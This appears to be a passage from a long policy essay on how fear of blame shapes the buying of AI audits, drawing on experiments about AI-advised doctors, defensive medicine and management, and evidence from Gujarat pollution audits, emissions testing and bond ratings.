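*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with new samples in the United States and Germany,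 including German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in such cases.

Arranging the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave makes it possible to see how much the AI's agreement was worth.

| People judging | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Larger dose, AI agreed | Larger dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
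| US adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among the US adults whom Tobia and colleagues surveyed in 2020, agreement from the AI made a difference of 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave. In the newer US sample, the difference was only 0.42 points, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or because the samples differed in some other way. Among the 248 German doctors, agreement made a clear difference only for the larger dose. This could be because experts think an unusual decision needs more support, but the sample was small.

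In every case where the doctor followed the AI's advice, that advice led to harm. People still found him more reasonable than a doctor who gave the same dose against the AI's advice, so an approval that proves wrong can still protect someone. Neither study can show whether the AI's approval reduced the blame or its warning increased it, because neither included a doctor without an AI.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) included a comparison with a radiologist who used no AI. Roughly 1,300 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had flagged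 the bleed and the radiologist had still reported nothing, about 73% sided with the patient. The lung-cancer case followed the same pattern.

An ignored warning therefore hurt the defendant much more than a clean opinion helped him. Suppose the brain-bleed figures applied to a company that will release its model whatever an audit finds. If the model then hurts someone, a clean report lowers the company's chance of losing in court by about 6 percentage points, and a warning raises it by about 17. On average, the audit helps this company only if the auditor would have caught the defect less than about a quarter of the time. If the 6-point drop is just chance, no audit helps it. A company that fixes the defects an auditor reports avoids the penalty for ignoring a warning. On these figures, audits therefore favour companies that intend to act on the findings and companies that have found an auditor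 unlikely to warn them.

Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI made mistakes, and this generally made them more lenient towards the radiologist. Missing a bleed is easier to excuse if an AI that rarely misses one missed it too, as is ignoring a warning from an AI that raises many false alarms. This suggests that ordinary people can use accuracy figures when they have them, so a more accurate audit might give better protection against blame. In most disputes over AI audits, however, no such figures would be available.

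In Andrew Reffett's *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability?* (2010), mock jurors were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified it as a risk and investigated it. An evaluator who records a concern about a model, investigates it and finds nothing could therefore fare worse in court than one who never had the concern. This is another reason to expect the bland reports that Power predicted.

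None of these experiments measured blame after an AI safety audit. A direct test would describe the same accident to all participants and vary only what came before it: no audit, a clean report from a demanding auditor, a clean report from a lenient one, or a warning that the company ignored. The comparison between the two clean reports would matter most, because it would show whether jurors blame the company less when it hired the more demanding auditor.

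### Accepting blame in public

David Miller and Andrew Reeves found in survey experiments that political executives who accepted blame for a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it (*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, 2022).

This seems to contradict the delegation games, but people in the two kinds of study were judging different things. Receivers in the games were punishing an act, while citizens were evaluating a leader, and a leader who blames a subordinate may look like a bad one. The principals in the games also never had to make excuses, because receivers could see who had made the choice.

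If the same is true of business, a chief executive who responds to an accident by pointing to an audit certificate may annoy the public, even if the certificate helps her in court. She might do better to accept responsibility and let somebody else bring up the audit. Her lawyers may object, because a plaintiff could quote the admission. A hospital's operating officer has less to gain from accepting responsibility publicly, since her job depends on what her superiors think, and Miller and Reeves did not study how superiors react.

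### Answering for the process or the outcome

An audit protects a manager from blame more when people judge her decision by how she made it (what psychologists call process accountability) than when they judge it by its result (outcome accountability). After an accident, an audit certificate is evidence that she took care, but it won't help her if the board judges her purely by results.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on process and outcome accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People who expected to explain how they had decided generally weighed the evidence more evenly than people who expected to answer for the result. Outcome accountability tended to make people stick with a failing course of action, perhaps because giving it up would have meant admitting a mistake.

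That is a reason to judge managers by their process, but doing so also lets them use the process as cover. People thought harder and more self-critically only when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they didn't know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it, and those who had already committed to a decision put their effort into defending it.

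An executive buying an AI audit often knows that the board wants a certificate, and she may already have announced a launch date. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that under these conditions she will look for an audit the board will accept and for arguments in favour of launching. A board that wanted her to think harder could tell her at the start that it will ask why she chose her auditor and which findings would have stopped the launch.

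People judge a decision partly by its result, even when they can see exactly how it was made. In Bartling and Fischbacher's main game, receivers took 1.31 points from a principal who delegated if the deputy was unfair, but only 0.24 if the deputy was fair, although the principal had done the same thing in both cases. A buyer who commissions a worthless audit and has no accident will probably never have to defend the audit.

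### From the laboratory to companies and courts

The punishers in the delegation games knew each player's options and choices. After an AI accident, people outside the company may not know what the auditor was allowed to examine or who approved the release. This confusion could protect an executive better than open delegation does, or it could make people assume the worst.

The games also left out the market for deputies. Oexl points out that an agent who regularly takes the blame for someone else would want to be paid for it, and a shrewd principal might choose an agent whom nobody can easily punish. An auditor whose contract caps its liability is one such agent. It's unclear whether the public would then blame the auditor anyway or go back to blaming the company.

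Some people also don't shift blame even when they easily could. In the version of Oexl's game where the deputy had a choice, 13 of 40 principals chose an unfair division themselves, although delegating would have earned them more on average. She thinks some of them may have felt it was wrong to hand the unfair decision to someone else. But the stakes were only a few dollars, and an executive who could lose her career might have fewer scruples.

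The medical studies measured opinions about a written story, which is simpler than a trial. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, real jurors would hear experts on both sides, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. They also excluded 693 participants who failed comprehension checks, though including them did not change the results. Courts have no such check, so a juror who misunderstands an AI evaluation can still vote.

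A doctor is also one identifiable person making one decision. When a company releases a model, a jury may judge the company while its board judges the manager, and an audit might persuade only one of them. The experiments don't measure dismissals, settlements or lost customers, the outcomes a buyer is likely to fear.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, has received its first claims that identify the use of AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article by Sokol on these claims. They will involve real defendants and money, but nobody will be able to rerun a case without the AI for comparison.

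## Defensive decisions in medicine and management

Since the 1990s, economists have measured defensive medicine by comparing real cases in which doctors work under different liability laws. Defensive medicine is care that doctors choose to protect themselves from legal claims, whether or not it helps the patient. A doctor who practises it makes a defensive decision, picking an option she believes is worse for the patient but easier to defend afterwards. Managers also make defensive decisions, at the expense of their organisations.

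*The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* divides defensive medicine into a positive form, assurance behaviour, in which doctors add tests and procedures, and a negative form, avoidance behaviour, in which they refuse to perform risky procedures. For example, a doctor might scan the brain of every patient with a headache so that no lawyer can say she missed a tumour, or a surgeon might turn away a frail patient because the family could sue.

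### What doctors report about themselves

In May 2003, David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. According to Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits*, 824 doctors took part, a response rate of 65%. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine and 92% said they had ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals, as reported in Fox News' *Doctors Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*.

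The 93% probably overstates how common the practice is among doctors in general. *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* explains that Studdert picked Pennsylvania because claims and rising premiums had hit it especially hard, and several insurers had just left the state. Doctors also had a reason to overreport defensive medicine, since they would benefit from laws that made it harder to sue them. And the survey counted doctors who practised defensively "sometimes" along with those who did so often, so the figure doesn't show how much of their work was affected.

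Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine vary widely. A 2009 report by Jackson Healthcare attributed about 30% of US health spending to defensive decisions. Most estimates are below 3%, according to the review *Defensive Medicine*, which also cites an estimate that 2.9% of the cost of inpatient care is purely defensive and another 10.1% is partly defensive. Doctors, like the hospital that wanted its X-ray system audited, seem to act for partly defensive reasons more often than purely defensive ones.

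The extra care may protect doctors from claims. In one hospital study that the review cites, doctors whose patients' stays cost an average of $39,379 faced a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1.5% for doctors whose patients' stays cost an average of $19,725. The review concludes that assurance behaviour worked. That is one explanation, but nobody assigned the doctors to spend more or less, and those who spent more may have had different patients. Their spending may also have prevented injuries, in which case some of it was good care rather than defensive medicine.

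### Removing the threat of a lawsuit

Studies of changes in the law don't depend on what doctors say about their motives. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared American states that limited malpractice liability in the 1980s with states that didn't. It covered all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease under Medicare, the federal insurance programme, in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, cut medical spending by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

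The extra spending caused by fear of lawsuits therefore did very little for patients' health. Kessler (1999), in *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, estimated that it cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient still alive after a year. By comparison, Kessler (2005), in *The Medical Liability System*, calculated that the overall growth in spending on heart attacks in that period cost about $50,000 per year of life saved. Kessler and McClellan also checked whether the reforming states differed in some unmeasured way by looking at laws that shortened the time patients had to sue. These laws should make no difference to elderly heart patients, whose injuries show up at once, and they had no effect on spending.

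Doctors are insured against most of the damages, but no insurance covers the time, the unpleasantness or the harm to a reputation, which may be why they still respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Kessler estimated that reducing the burden of legal defence by a quarter would cut the intensity of treatment for these patients by about 6%. If executives also want to avoid that burden, an audit could be worth buying because it might spare them depositions, even when the company or its insurer would pay any damages.

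The US Military Health System offers an even cleaner comparison, because some of its patients cannot sue at all. Active-duty personnel have no right to sue over care from military doctors on a base. Their relatives can, as can retirees, and everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate what happens when the threat disappears. If *A* is the average amount of care for active-duty patients and *D* the average for the others, the estimate is in essence

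$$(A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{civilian}})-(D_{\text{base}}-D_{\text{civilian}})$$

The first bracket compares active-duty patients who can't sue with those who can. But military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so the second bracket subtracts those differences by using patients who can sue in both places. Frakes and Gruber also followed what happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go where they could sue.

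A study of military patients found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In the working-paper version, patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Military patients are healthier than average and more of their doctors are salaried, so the figures may not apply to other hospitals.

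Defensive motives accounted for only 5% of spending, though 93% of Studdert's doctors admitted to them. The two figures measure different things in different places, but they are a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI buyers. Even if nine in ten compliance officers said they had commissioned an audit for protection, most audit spending could still have gone on work they would have wanted anyway.

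The threat of a lawsuit also seems to do little for the quality of care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found that most studies showed no link between liability risk and quality or outcomes. Part of the reason may be that the courts are inaccurate. Kessler cites research from New York in which only 1 in 15 patients injured through negligence received compensation, while five-sixths of compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. A doctor in such a system gains more from having a scan on file than from being careful in ways that nobody can see.

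### When less liability leads to more surgery

Fear of lawsuits can also keep doctors from doing too much, as research on childbirth shows. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) studied American birth records from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed their liability laws. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%, while a change to the rule of "joint and several liability" reduced caesareans by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%.

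Currie and MacLeod explain this with a model in which a doctor chooses her probability of error, *α*. Avoiding errors takes effort, and each error carries an expected liability of *H*. When *H* falls, she takes less care. If the procedure is riskier than waiting, she also performs it more often, because liability deters her less. Caesareans fit this description, since American doctors earn roughly twice as much from them as from normal deliveries and spend less time on them.

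Under joint and several liability, an injured patient can collect all of the damages from any one defendant, even one who was only slightly at fault. The reforms in the study restricted this to defendants who bore at least half of the responsibility. In the model, a doctor's expected liability is

$$\lambda H_D\,\alpha + (1-\lambda)H_H\,\alpha_H$$

Here *H_D* is the expected liability from an error by the doctor, *H_H* is the expected liability from an error by the hospital's staff, and *α_H* is the staff's probability of error. The weight *λ* measures how far the doctor's liability depends on her own conduct. At *λ* = 1, she is liable only for her own errors. At lower values, she pays for some of the staff's errors and the hospital pays for some of hers. The reform raises *λ*, so she saves more by being careful.

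Other results support this account. Neither reform affected complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as a breech birth, or newborns' scores on a standard health check. The finding about caps is less secure than the one about joint liability because it depends on analysing all the reforms together, and states often passed several at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The effect of the joint-liability reform on complications held up when Currie and MacLeod analysed that reform alone.

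The heart and childbirth studies are consistent with each other. A doctor who didn't fear being sued would order fewer tests for a heart patient, but she might perform more caesareans, because they are quick and well paid. The effect of a change in liability therefore depends on what a person would do if nobody could blame them.

### Custom as a legal standard

Courts judge a doctor's care partly by what other doctors do. American states used to compare doctors with others in their own area, but over time many adopted a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests shrank by 30 to 50% after a state made this change. Frakes (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found that surgery rates also converged,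 especially in rural counties.

Moving toward the national rate for a treatment does not necessarily improve care. If doctors in a state with an unusually high or low rate had been right, the change left some of their patients worse off. A standard can also require better care instead of typical care. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found evidence that quality may improve when the law expects doctors to meet a higher clinical standard, but no evidence that it fell when the law accepted a lower one.

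Defensive habits can also become custom. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% of respondents said they ordered imaging purely for defensive purposes, and 66% said the same about consulting other doctors. Patients with back pain now often get an MRI scan when a physical examination might once have decided whether they needed one. Once most surgeons order the scan, a surgeon who doesn't departs from normal practice, and a lawyer can use that against her. Ordering the scan then protects surgeons even when they learn little from it.

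### Managers who cover themselves

Most people who commission AI audits are managers, and they have less reason than doctors to expect a personal lawsuit. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

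Artinger and his co-authors consider these figures conservative, because managers may be reluctant to admit to such decisions even anonymously. The invitation was also passed down the hierarchy from each manager to the next, so those who feared what their subordinates would report could choose not to forward it. However, the wording of the question may have raised the figures. It described such decisions as frequent in organisations, which makes it easier to admit to them and may suggest that doing so is the normal answer.

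About 35% of the defensive decisions that managers described involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% involved giving in to pressure from above. To avoid a confrontation, one manager kept a senior colleague who he was fairly sure would do harm, and some of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another, under pressure from superiors, gave a job to an internal candidate instead of a better-qualified outsider. Few managers saw legal consequences as an important cause of defensive decisions.

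The figure of 2.5 in ten includes some decisions that weren't made to avoid blame, which is the motive that matters for audits. Some managers described a shortage of staff, and one had stuck with a bad IT contractor because looking for another took effort. The survey can't show what causes defensive decisions, although managers reported fewer of them in teams that responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than for someone to blame.

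Artinger and his co-authors begin their article with a manager who has already made up her mind but hires a consulting firm so that she can blame the consultants if the plan fails. This is the practice closest to buying an audit as protection against blame. They regard it as defensive because the organisation would do better to save the fee and let the manager stand by her decision. They present the practice as common knowledge in business and did not measure how often it happens.

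A later experiment comes closer to establishing a cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. They studied psychological safety (the belief that one can take risks and admit mistakes without blame) and authentic leadership (having an honest, consistent boss). Managers decided more defensively when both were missing. A summary by Tran, Nandula and colleagues (2025), *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace*, puts the figures at about 18% when both were missing and 12% when only psychological safety was missing. Neither factor made a significant difference on its own.

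The experiment also produced an estimate, based on the managers' own guesses, that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. According to Tran and colleagues, managers thought that 20% of their own most important decisions were defensive, but put the figure for their colleagues at 34%. They also thought a defensive choice was worth about 70% as much as the best one. If 34% of decisions each lose 30% of their value, the total loss is about 10%. With the 20% figure, it is 6%. The published estimate therefore seems to depend on what managers believe about each other, and on the assumption that revenue rises and falls with the value of these decisions.

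Defensive managers sometimes make choices that are risky for their organisation. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of analysts before the 2008 financial crisis who knew that their institutions held toxic investments. They went along with everyone else because they feared being blamed if they sold and the bubble didn't burst. An executive who releases an AI model because every competitor has released a similar one could also be following others to avoid blame.

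### What a doctor's habits would predict for AI

If people bought AI evaluations the way doctors order scans, they would buy too many. They would choose tests that are easy to order and leave a record, even when they expected to learn little from them. A hospital might commission a third bias audit of a system that had passed two, because a new chief executive had just arrived and there seemed to be little documentation on file.

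AI developers would also buy the same tests as everyone else. The doctors Frakes studied moved towards national practice when it became the legal standard for judging their care, and developers would probably move towards whatever set of tests a court was likely to treat as normal. A developer with an unusual but better test would have little reason to keep paying for it.

Avoidance would take several forms. A council might reject a useful system because the public would notice if it failed but not the benefits lost by rejecting it. Evaluators might decline to test the most dangerous models, as surgeons turn down frail patients. A developer might leave the hardest questions out of its audit.

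The exact wording of an AI liability law would matter a great deal. Two reforms that both seemed to help defendants had opposite effects on childbirth, so we shouldn't expect "more liability" or "less liability" for AI to have one predictable result.

### How an audit buyer differs from a doctor

A doctor who orders a scan is having somebody else examined, usually at an insurer's expense, whereas a developer pays to have its own product examined and has to deal with the findings. Procurers fall somewhere between the two.

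| | Doctor ordering a scan | Hospital auditing a vendor's system | Developer auditing its own model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the test examines | The patient | Another company's product | The developer's product |
| Who pays for it | Mostly an insurer | The hospital, perhaps with the vendor | The developer |
| Who loses from bad news | The patient and the insurer | Mostly the vendor, though the hospital loses time | The developer |
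| Who decides how hard to look | The doctor, within what the scanner can show | The hospital, if the vendor gives access | The developer, through scope and access |

Kessler uses an example to show why it matters who pays. A test costs $500 and has a 1% chance of giving the patient an extra year of life, so it is worth doing only if the patient values that year at $50,000 or more. If insurance covers 95% of the bill, the doctor and patient have to consider only the remaining $25, and will go ahead even if they value the year at $2,500. Kessler thought that defensive medicine would probably not be an important social problem if patients and doctors bore the costs themselves.

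Some evidence supports his view. In areas where many patients belonged to managed-care plans, which limit what doctors spend, there was less defensive treatment left for liability reform to remove, at least for patients with milder heart disease. Doctors can order too many tests without profiting from them, as long as somebody else pays. The military doctors were more likely than others to be on a salary, and they still appear to have tested more when patients could sue.

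A developer could refuse even a free test. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of finding a defect that would cost $100,000 to repair. If nobody finds the defect, it will do $300,000 of damage to other people, and the developer will lose $60,000 through blame. Counting everybody's losses, the test has an expected benefit of $2,000, which easily justifies a $500 fee. But a developer that repairs what it finds would spend $100,000 to save itself $60,000, so it expects to lose $400 by taking the test, before paying any fee.

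In the earlier model of the shield, the cost of repair and the extra fee for a better audit both discourage a buyer from looking for problems. A doctor faces almost no cost and may even gain, because an insurer pays for the scan and she can be paid to treat what it reveals. Almost any remaining fear of blame is then enough to make her want another test. A developer has to pay for both the better audit and the repairs, and repairs can make it miss a launch date. The model therefore predicts that doctors will test too much and that developers may search too little.

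Unlike the doctor, the developer can also make its test less likely to find a problem. An MRI scan ordered for defensive reasons will still show a tumour if there is one to see. But a developer can agree with its auditor to test the model only in English, or without the tools that customers will give it. This limited audit might protect the developer from blame almost as well as a full one, with a much lower chance of bad news.

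A closer medical parallel would be a surgeon who hires an outsider to review her complication rate and can choose which operations the reviewer sees. Research on defensive scans provides little evidence of how many surgeons would do that.

But the manager who commissions the audit doesn't pay for it with her own money, so she is like a doctor whose patient is insured. If she also isn't responsible for the launch date, as a compliance officer may not be, she might order far more testing than the company would like. If someone keener to launch decided what the audits covered, the company could buy too many of them and still not look hard enough for defects.

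### Which predictions survive

The medical prediction of low-value testing applies to AI developers in an altered form. A developer that wants protection from blame can be expected to buy many tests that are unlikely to find anything expensive to fix, and to avoid the ones that might. It could run many familiar benchmarks but never pay anyone to spend a month trying to break its safeguards. A large evaluation budget therefore doesn't show that a developer is looking hard for problems. The original prediction fits public buyers better, because they examine other companies' products with taxpayers' money, though a council with a tight budget may still skip the audit.

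Conformity is the prediction that carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on who pays or who receives the bad news. Anyone a court may compare with others has a reason to act like them. AI developers don't yet have a settled custom to copy, so the first widely used set of tests is unusually important. It could bring careless developers up to a common level, but it could also give careful ones an excuse to drop anything the others don't do.

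The comparison with medicine also holds for avoidance, though developers have a different reason for it. A surgeon avoids a frail patient because the operation may go wrong, whereas a developer avoids a hard question because the test may reveal a problem with its model. Reassuring the developer that nobody will blame it for a botched test would therefore achieve little. Making bad results less damaging to the developer, for instance by allowing time for repairs before publication, might help. Evaluators' reason for avoidance is almost the same as surgeons', since they could be sued over a dangerous model that they passed.

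The management studies add a reason for blame avoidance that is unrelated to the courts. If managers mostly decide defensively to avoid conflict or please their superiors, some will choose a lenient auditor because they don't want an argument with the head of product. A change in liability law might then have little effect on them. The findings on psychological safety suggest that a manager's ability to delay a launch without damaging her career could matter more. This evidence comes largely from German organisations, and an American developer facing several lawsuits may be quite different.

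The effects of liability rules on AI would also depend on their wording, and the childbirth study is the best guide to the direction of those effects. Without legal pressure, a developer racing competitors will probably release early, much as an obstetrician may favour the quicker and better-paid procedure. Capping the developer's liability would then remove a restraint. A rule that tied each party's liability more closely to its own conduct could make the developer, the hospital that uses the model and the auditor all more careful, provided that a court could work out who had done what, which may be much harder after an AI accident than in a delivery room. Similarly, the effect of safe harbours for audited AI would depend on what kind of audit qualified.

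Kessler and McClellan, like Frakes and Gruber, found that patients were no worse off when doctors had less to fear from the courts, because the care that disappeared had been doing little good. That reassurance does not carry over to an AI developer that already searches too little for problems, because it has no useless testing to cut. If the developer runs a difficult test only because it fears blame, weakening the threat could remove the test most likely to have found something.

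## Evidence from industries where the inspected party pays the auditor

In many industries, companies choose and pay their outside inspectors, as AI developers usually do. Economists have compared some of these inspectors' reports with independent measurements. They also ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, in which some factories lost the right to choose their auditor.

### How Gujarat's factories bought pollution audits

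Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. A factory that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity, and one whose audit shows a violation can face a fine or closure. Each factory therefore needed an audit and wanted it to show no violations, and it hired and paid the auditor itself.

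The scheme barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, required their teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that many auditors probably never took all the readings they reported. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some reports reportedly sold for as little as 10,000.

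Nobody involved thought the audit reports were reliable. The regulator considered them useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

Duflo and her co-authors measured how wrong the reports were by hiring engineers from independent technical colleges to repeat the auditors' readings at the same places. These back-checks covered several air and water pollutants. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of the factories as within the legal limit, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

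The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. The auditors probably wrote down a number just under the limit because that was cheaper than taking a proper sample. If so, even a true report of compliance gave the regulator very little information.

### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

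The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, picked at random, entered a reformed audit system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the findings. Auditors knew that engineers would recheck a random 20% of their readings, but not which ones.

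In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The 50% of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next 25% earned 40,000 and the least accurate 25% earned 35,000.

The table compares the two systems across all pollutants at the end of the second year. Auditors can't have caught more violations than they reported, so dividing the second row by the first gives an upper limit on their sensitivity.

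| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible sensitivity | 35% | 86% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39% of airborne-particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

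In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm tended to report more pollution where the factory had not hired it. The difference in reporting therefore did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. A regulator who banned the worst auditors but left the others to compete for clients might have achieved little.

About six months after the last audit, factories in the reformed system were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of its responses when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit,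 but less than 10% when they found pollution up to one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported its pollution accurately.

The size of the fall is uncertain because a few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers believe those readings were genuine, partly because those factories had a record of violations.

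### What the experiment can say about each part of the reform

Duflo and her co-authors tested the reform as a single package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment might have produced most of the effect, or it might have had no effect without the back-checks. They did not have enough factories to test the parts separately.

They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, back-checks would be a weak deterrent because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. With higher fees but no back-checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

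There is weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, pay for accuracy and back-checks. When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But everyone in that system switched to the new pay at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. There was also tentative evidence that auditors began to report more accurately in the ordinary system after a recent back-check at one of their ordinary clients. A government that introduced only random assignment, or only back-checks, could not rely on the 80% figure.

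The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits roughly estimated at $7,300. It ran for only two years, and back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors if it had gone on longer. It was also backed by a regulator willing to punish factories. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the factories that submitted audits had their power or water cut off at least once. Where nobody acts on bad reports, more accurate audits might not change what companies do.

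### Customers who can drive to the next garage

In New York State, garages that test vehicle emissions compete for customers who want their cars to pass. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. A garage that does so may keep a customer who spends thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

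*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the following year. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

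Garages close together might have tested cars in better condition, or might have learnt tricks from each other. To check these explanations, the study used 442 facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university. These facilities had no customers to lose, and they were not more lenient when more garages were nearby.

There was also evidence of how mechanics cheated. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, but several indicators then show that the computer has not yet rechecked the car. The rules allowed two such indicators on cars built before 2001 and only one on newer cars, which made this kind of cheating easier with older cars. Competition among garages raised the pass rate for older cars and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. It also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners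 were less likely to switch garages.

These figures measure only the effect of competition. Total leniency is probably much larger, since earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed had passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

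The results are consistent with Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model of credit ratings, in which competition can make reports less accurate. New garages, which most needed customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Rating agencies used to sell their bond ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used this difference to test whether the payer affected the rating.

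Before S&P switched, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. Afterwards, they rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that S&P's ratings rose because bonds in general had become safer.

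S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P wanted to please its new customers. But higher ratings can be just as accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that issuer-paid agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. It argues that being paid by issuers brought the agencies closer to them and gave the agencies better access to private information.

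Both accounts could be partly right. Private information is probably most useful for risky bonds, whose issuers also most want a better rating. So the pattern Jiang and his co-authors found doesn't settle whether S&P became more lenient or better informed. The Gujarat experiment doesn't have this problem because the back-checks measured the pollution itself.

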